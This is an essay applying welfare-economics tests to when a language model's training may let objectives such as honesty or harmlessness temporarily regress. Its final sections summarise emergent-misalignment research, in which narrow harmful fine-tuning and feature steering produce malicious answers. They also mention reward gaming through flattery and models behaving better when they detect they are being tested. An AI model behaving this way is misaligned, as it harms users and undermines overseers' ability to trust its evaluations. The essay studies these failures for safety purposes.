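Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, supported this test. He compared adding up different people's satisfaction to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The sum needs weights, and equal weights are one choice among many. Adding a helpfulness reward to an honesty reward raises the same problem, because the two reward models share no scale.

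A regression in training passes Kaldor's test if further training *could* restore the objective that fell and still leave a gain elsewhere. In a temporary regression, the objective actually recovers. A developer who releases a model after the fall but before the recovery can claim only that such a recovery is possible.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the weaker claim can justify contradictory decisions. Suppose a fixed budget of further training could move each of two imaginary models to the scores in the last column.

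| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 62 and 82 |
| Q | 60 | 80 | 82 and 62 |

Replacing P with Q passes Kaldor's test because Q could be trained into a model that beats P on both objectives, but replacing Q with P passes for the same reason. A developer who applies the test and skips the training could therefore switch back and forth indefinitely, recording an improvement each time. Scitovsky's solution is to accept a change only if the reverse change fails the test. Carrying out the training also solves the problem, since a model with scores of 82 and 62 dominates P.

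A government can be unable to compensate everyone who loses from a policy, even if it wants to. *Pigou Creates Losers* shows that whether a policy with a net gain can leave everybody better off depends on the size of the gain and on how well the government can predict each person's loss from the information it uses to set the payments. For a petrol tax aimed at carbon emissions, the predictions are too poor, and some people lose whatever the government does with the revenue. Developers face a similar difficulty with individual prompts. Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicts which items a new model version will get wrong, so a team cannot easily direct extra training at the users affected. A team can more easily restore performance on an objective that has its own test than reverse scattered individual losses.

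### Tax reform in small steps that help everyone

Guesnerie (1977), in *On the direction of tax reform*, studied a problem very close to strict non-regression. A government cannot jump to the ideal tax system, so it moves in small steps, each of which must be feasible and benefit everyone. Krause (2004), in *The Dynamic Process of Tax Reform*, explains the focus on small steps by noting that real tax changes are slow and piecemeal.

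Guesnerie's best-known result is that production may have to become inefficient for a while. Murty and Russell (2002), in *Externality Policy Reform*, restate it in a form that resembles the mathematics of MGDA. Let the vector $\delta$ be a small change in the prices consumers pay and in a payment that everyone receives. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of person $i$'s welfare with respect to these instruments, and let $c$ be the gradient of the cost of producing what people then demand. A reform benefits everyone and is feasible if

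$$u_i\cdot\delta > 0 \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad c\cdot\delta \le 0$$

If $c\cdot\delta$ is zero, the economy uses everything it produces. If it is negative, some goods go to waste. *Production efficiency and excess supply* (Reinhorn, 2013) describes this waste as a surplus that the government buys and stockpiles, to nobody's benefit.

Suppose that some reforms benefit everyone and that $c$ is not zero. Then *every* feasible reform that benefits everyone creates waste if and only if

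$$c = -\sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero}$$

If this equation holds and $\delta$ benefits everyone, then $c\cdot\delta = -\sum_i\alpha_i\,u_i\cdot\delta$, which is negative. This proves one direction, and the other follows from a standard theorem about linear inequalities. The waste is temporary because, in this model, production is efficient again once no further reform can benefit everyone.

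Nobody's welfare falls at any point in this result, so it does not support temporary regressions in protected objectives. Only production efficiency gets worse, and the rule does not protect it. The lesson for training is that a path on which every protected objective improves may require some intermediate quantity to get worse, so a developer who applies the rule to intermediate quantities can block that path. In the medical-training run, for example, test scores dipped while text prediction did not.

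According to Murty and Russell, in an economy with distorting taxes there may be no reform that benefits everyone without increasing something harmful, such as tobacco smoke. The increase can lower production costs enough to fund payments that leave even the people who breathe the smoke better off. A rule that air-quality readings must never worsen would forbid this reform, even though a rule protecting people's welfare would permit it.

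The waste in Guesnerie's result also disappears if the government has one more instrument. Suppose it can raise a uniform payment to everyone, and higher incomes raise the cost of what people buy. More income makes each person better off, so the part of each $u_i$ that corresponds to the payment is positive. The equation above would then require the corresponding part of $c$ to be negative, but it is positive by assumption, so the equation cannot hold. The government hands out the surplus instead of storing it. Murty and Russell credit this argument to Guesnerie's later work and to Smith's *Tax reform and temporary inefficiency* (1983). Similarly, in training, randomising between whole models removed the barrier in the one-parameter example without any loss along the way. Before accepting a regression, a developer should check whether an extra degree of freedom, such as a second model or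 more parameters, makes it unnecessary.

Requiring that a reform leave nobody worse off can also make it take a long time. Greulich, Laczó and Marcet (2022) look for the best reform of labour and capital taxes that meets this requirement. Capital taxes eventually fall to zero, but only after staying high for a long time, while the government cuts labour taxes and runs early deficits. The requirement applies to each person's welfare over a whole lifetime rather than in each year, so it is already looser than a check at every step.

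A lifetime test assumes that whoever loses early is still there to gain later. That assumption does not hold in Krause's model, where each of the three generations lives for one period, so nothing that happens in the third period can repay the first generation. Krause therefore considers a separate constraint under which the first generation must not lose.

### Bargaining over the final result

In bargaining theory, each side compares the final agreement with what it would get if the talks failed, which economists call the *disagreement point*. Draft proposals along the way may favour either side, and they harm nobody because nobody has to live under them. John Nash's solution from 1950 picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Using losses, with $d_i$ as the disagreement point, this means

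$$\max_f\; (d_1-f_1)(d_2-f_2) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_1\le d_1,\; f_2\le d_2$$

In the earlier example, the available models have positive losses with $f_1f_2\ge 4$. If the disagreement point is (4, 4), the Nash solution is (2, 2). Suppose instead that the two sides first reach (3, 2) and make it the new disagreement point. The solution becomes about (2.45, 1.63), which is worse for the first side and better for the second. A binding interim agreement therefore changes the final bargain, and a rule that compares every checkpoint with the previous one makes each checkpoint such an agreement.

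This supports checking the final model against a fixed baseline while allowing regressions during training. It gives less guidance on which baseline to choose. Almost any checkpoint compares well with the untrained model, but people who use a released model would reasonably say that their disagreement point is the version they have now.

### Conditions for accepting a fall

The strongest condition is that **nobody uses the model while it is worse**. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and an update raises its rate of harmful answers from 1 percent to 2 percent for two weeks. That adds 140,000 harmful answers. If the next version lowers the rate to 0.5 percent, it takes 28 days to prevent as many, compared with the original 1 percent, and it mostly prevents them for other people. A later improvement doesn't help someone who has already acted on bad medical advice. Use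 inside the company counts too, because a checkpoint that labels data for another model or reviews code can introduce errors that remain after it is replaced.

Developers should also **measure the regression and limit its depth and duration in advance**. They need to test often enough to find the lowest point, which occasional tests missed in De Lange and colleagues' experiments. Setting the limits in advance matters because a team that has already spent a month on a run has a strong incentive to wait another week.

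A bound alone can make things worse. In the barrier problem, an allowance that was slightly too small left training stuck in the trap. The developer must therefore be able to **restore an earlier checkpoint**, including the optimiser's internal state if training is to resume from there. Suppose an attempt to cross a valley costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$ and is then worth $G$. With a checkpoint to return to, the attempt pays off on average if

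$$pG > C$$

Without one, a failed attempt also leaves a lasting loss $L$, and the condition becomes

$$pG > C + (1-p)L$$

If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of producing a gain of 10, its expected gain is 2. That makes the attempt worthwhile if the regression is a temporary loss of 1, but a bad idea if it is a lasting loss of 5.

There should be **evidence that the present model is dominated**. Otherwise, the regression may be the start of a lasting trade-off between objectives. Good evidence would be a model of similar size and training cost that scores higher on every protected objective, or a smaller version of the same run that went through a dip and finished ahead. Flat training curves and strong gradient conflict are not evidence of dominance. If the developer already has a model that dominates the present one, switching to it is simpler than training through a dip.

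This condition can be looser than the others. When a run is private and a checkpoint is saved, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and trying is often the cheapest way to learn whether a better model exists. Requiring proof in advance would recreate the deadlock of the zero-tolerance bandit. Stronger evidence is needed when an attempt is expensive or when people might interact with the model.

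Finally, **the finished model has to pass against a fixed baseline on every protected objective**, so any temporary regression must be made up by then. The test should be a non-inferiority test on prompts not used in training, and the baseline should stay the same from release to release so that small losses within the test's margin cannot accumulate. If the model fails, the developer goes back to the checkpoint, however large the gains elsewhere.

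### Three cases

Suppose a developer faces the following falls, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What falls | Baseline | Lowest point | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness during a private training run | 97 | 91 | 98 |
| Helpfulness in Swahili after a release | 60 | 57 | 64, promised in the next version |
| Honesty, while helpfulness rises from 70 to 80 | 80 | 74 | 74 |

The dip in harmlessness is defensible because no user interacts with the model while it scores 91, and the finished model beats the baseline. The run would also have stayed within a bound of eight points, had the developer set one beforehand. A strict rule at every update would have ended the run without protecting anyone, since no users were at risk. The dip would no longer be defensible if staff were using intermediate checkpoints, or if the score of 98 comes from the reward model that training was maximising.

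The Swahili case fails the first condition. Restoring the old version would stop further harm but would not repair what had already happened, and the promised 64 may come too late for people who have stopped using the chatbot. The gains for English speakers don't help Swahili speakers either. The developer could simply keep the old model running for Swahili and give the new one to everybody else. It would have to pay to run both models, but Swahili speakers would keep the quality they have now. The regression would be easier to defend if the old model had a serious fault that endangered Swahili speakers, because they would then be losing some helpfulness in return for their own safety.

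Honesty never recovers in the third case, so the regression is permanent however carefully the model is trained. Accepting it may still be the right decision. As Hicks points out, there are usually many optimal arrangements, some of which cannot be reached from a given starting point without making somebody worse off. A strict rule permanently excludes those. Few people would refuse the move from B to D in the opening table of four models, for example. Such a choice requires someone to state openly how much one objective is worth in terms of another, and calling the loss temporary avoids that discussion.

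Honesty is also an unusually risky objective to let regress. Developers rely partly on a model's reports about its own reasoning and work to judge whether it is safe. If those reports become less reliable, it gets harder to detect regressions in other objectives and to enforce the remaining conditions. A six-point loss of honesty may therefore do more harm than a six-point loss of brevity, even if the developer values the two equally in an answer.

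### Does lost safety come back?

Safety training can erode badly, as it did when Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness alone. A regression can also extend far beyond the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also produced it with other synthetic datasets, with reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that had never had safety training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

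They then restored good behaviour with further training on just a few hundred harmless examples, about a hundredth of the number of prompts in the last stage of InstructGPT's training.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the damage suggests why so little training is needed to repair it. They compared the network's internal activity before and after the harmful training, using *sparse autoencoders*, which break it down into many separate directions, or features. Several of the features that changed correspond to a "misaligned persona". The one with the strongest effect represents a toxic character, and its activity can be used to predict whether a model will misbehave. If harmful training mainly makes such a character more active, the knowledge of how to behave well is still in the network, and a little ordinary training can restore the good behavior.

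Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened features related to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. They then *steered* the models by directly adjusting a single feature while the model was writing. This brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rate of bad answers. Steering in the opposite direction made well-aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

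The 62 percent result means that the features that produce malicious answers are present in a well-behaved model, and that a small internal change is enough to bring them out. So when a few hundred examples restore a model's scores, the harmful features have probably become less active rather than disappeared. They may be as hard to reactivate as they were before the regression, in which case nothing is lost, or they may now be easier to reactivate. Ordinary test prompts cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a researcher could do so by giving the repaired model and a copy that never regressed the same small amount of harmful training and seeing which one fails first.

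Tests can also miss rare failures. If a repaired model gives no bad answers to 300 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. If the original rate was 0.1 percent, failures could have become ten times as common without appearing in the test. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. Some failures may occur only in settings that neither the repair data nor the test covers, such as long conversations or work with software tools. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

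Vetter and colleagues also give a reason to test behaviour instead of relying on a review of the training data. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did, even when a different model was trained. A reviewer screening by topic would have rated both sets equally dangerous.

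None of this shows that a safety regression is useful. The researchers caused the damage to study it, and a model that returns to its old behaviour has only got back to where it began. A developer who wants only the old behaviour can restore a checkpoint, which is exact and needs no training. Repair that needs little training is valuable when the model has gained something else during the regression that the developer wants to keep. The evidence so far does not establish how much of such a gain survives the repair.

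### Reasons to stay strict

Any rule that lets one objective fall because others rise needs an exchange rate between them, so an error in one objective's score can harm another objective. Suppose a helpfulness reward model gives long, flattering answers five points too many. Under a lenient rule, such as the lenient mask in Pareto-Lenient Consensus or a plain weighted sum, those false points can offset a fall in harmlessness. Under a strict rule, the model may still game the helpfulness score by flattering, but the false points cannot justify a fall in objectives whose scores are sound.

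A lenient rule also relies on a forecast of recovery, usually made by people who would like to continue. Such forecasts can be wrong: InstructGPT never fully recovered from its alignment tax, and much of the dip in De Lange and colleagues' hardest test was permanent. Recovery becomes even less likely after a release, because the users who gained already have what they wanted and the company has moved on to the next model. The users who lost are then in much the same position as Kaldor's landlords, whose compensation was possible but not guaranteed. Blocking the release until a test shows that the objective has recovered protects them better than a plan to fix it afterwards.

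Whether a regression is justified also depends on which objectives lose. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, a person choosing a decision rule can accept one that requires less than unanimity because later decisions will sometimes favor them and sometimes not. Suppose that each of 20 updates takes two points from one of ten objectives and gives one point to each of the others. If the losing objective is random each time, the expected net gain for each objective is 14 points. If the same objective always loses, it finishes 40 points down while the other nine each gain 20.

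Training looks more like the second case. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics runs, the losses always fell on accuracy. At every update, objectives that are hard to learn have weak gradients, and groups that write few of the prompts have little weight in the average. The argument that losses even out is therefore least reliable for the objectives and groups that non-regression rules are meant to protect.

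Developers can guard against this without forbidding every regression. They can track each objective's total change from the fixed baseline and allow no further drop in any that is already below it. They can also forbid any drop in harmlessness while tolerating some in brevity or tone. This rules out some possible routes to a better model, including the dip from 97 to 91 that ended at 98. That may be justified for a model with dangerous capabilities, because even a private checkpoint could leak or act on its own during training.
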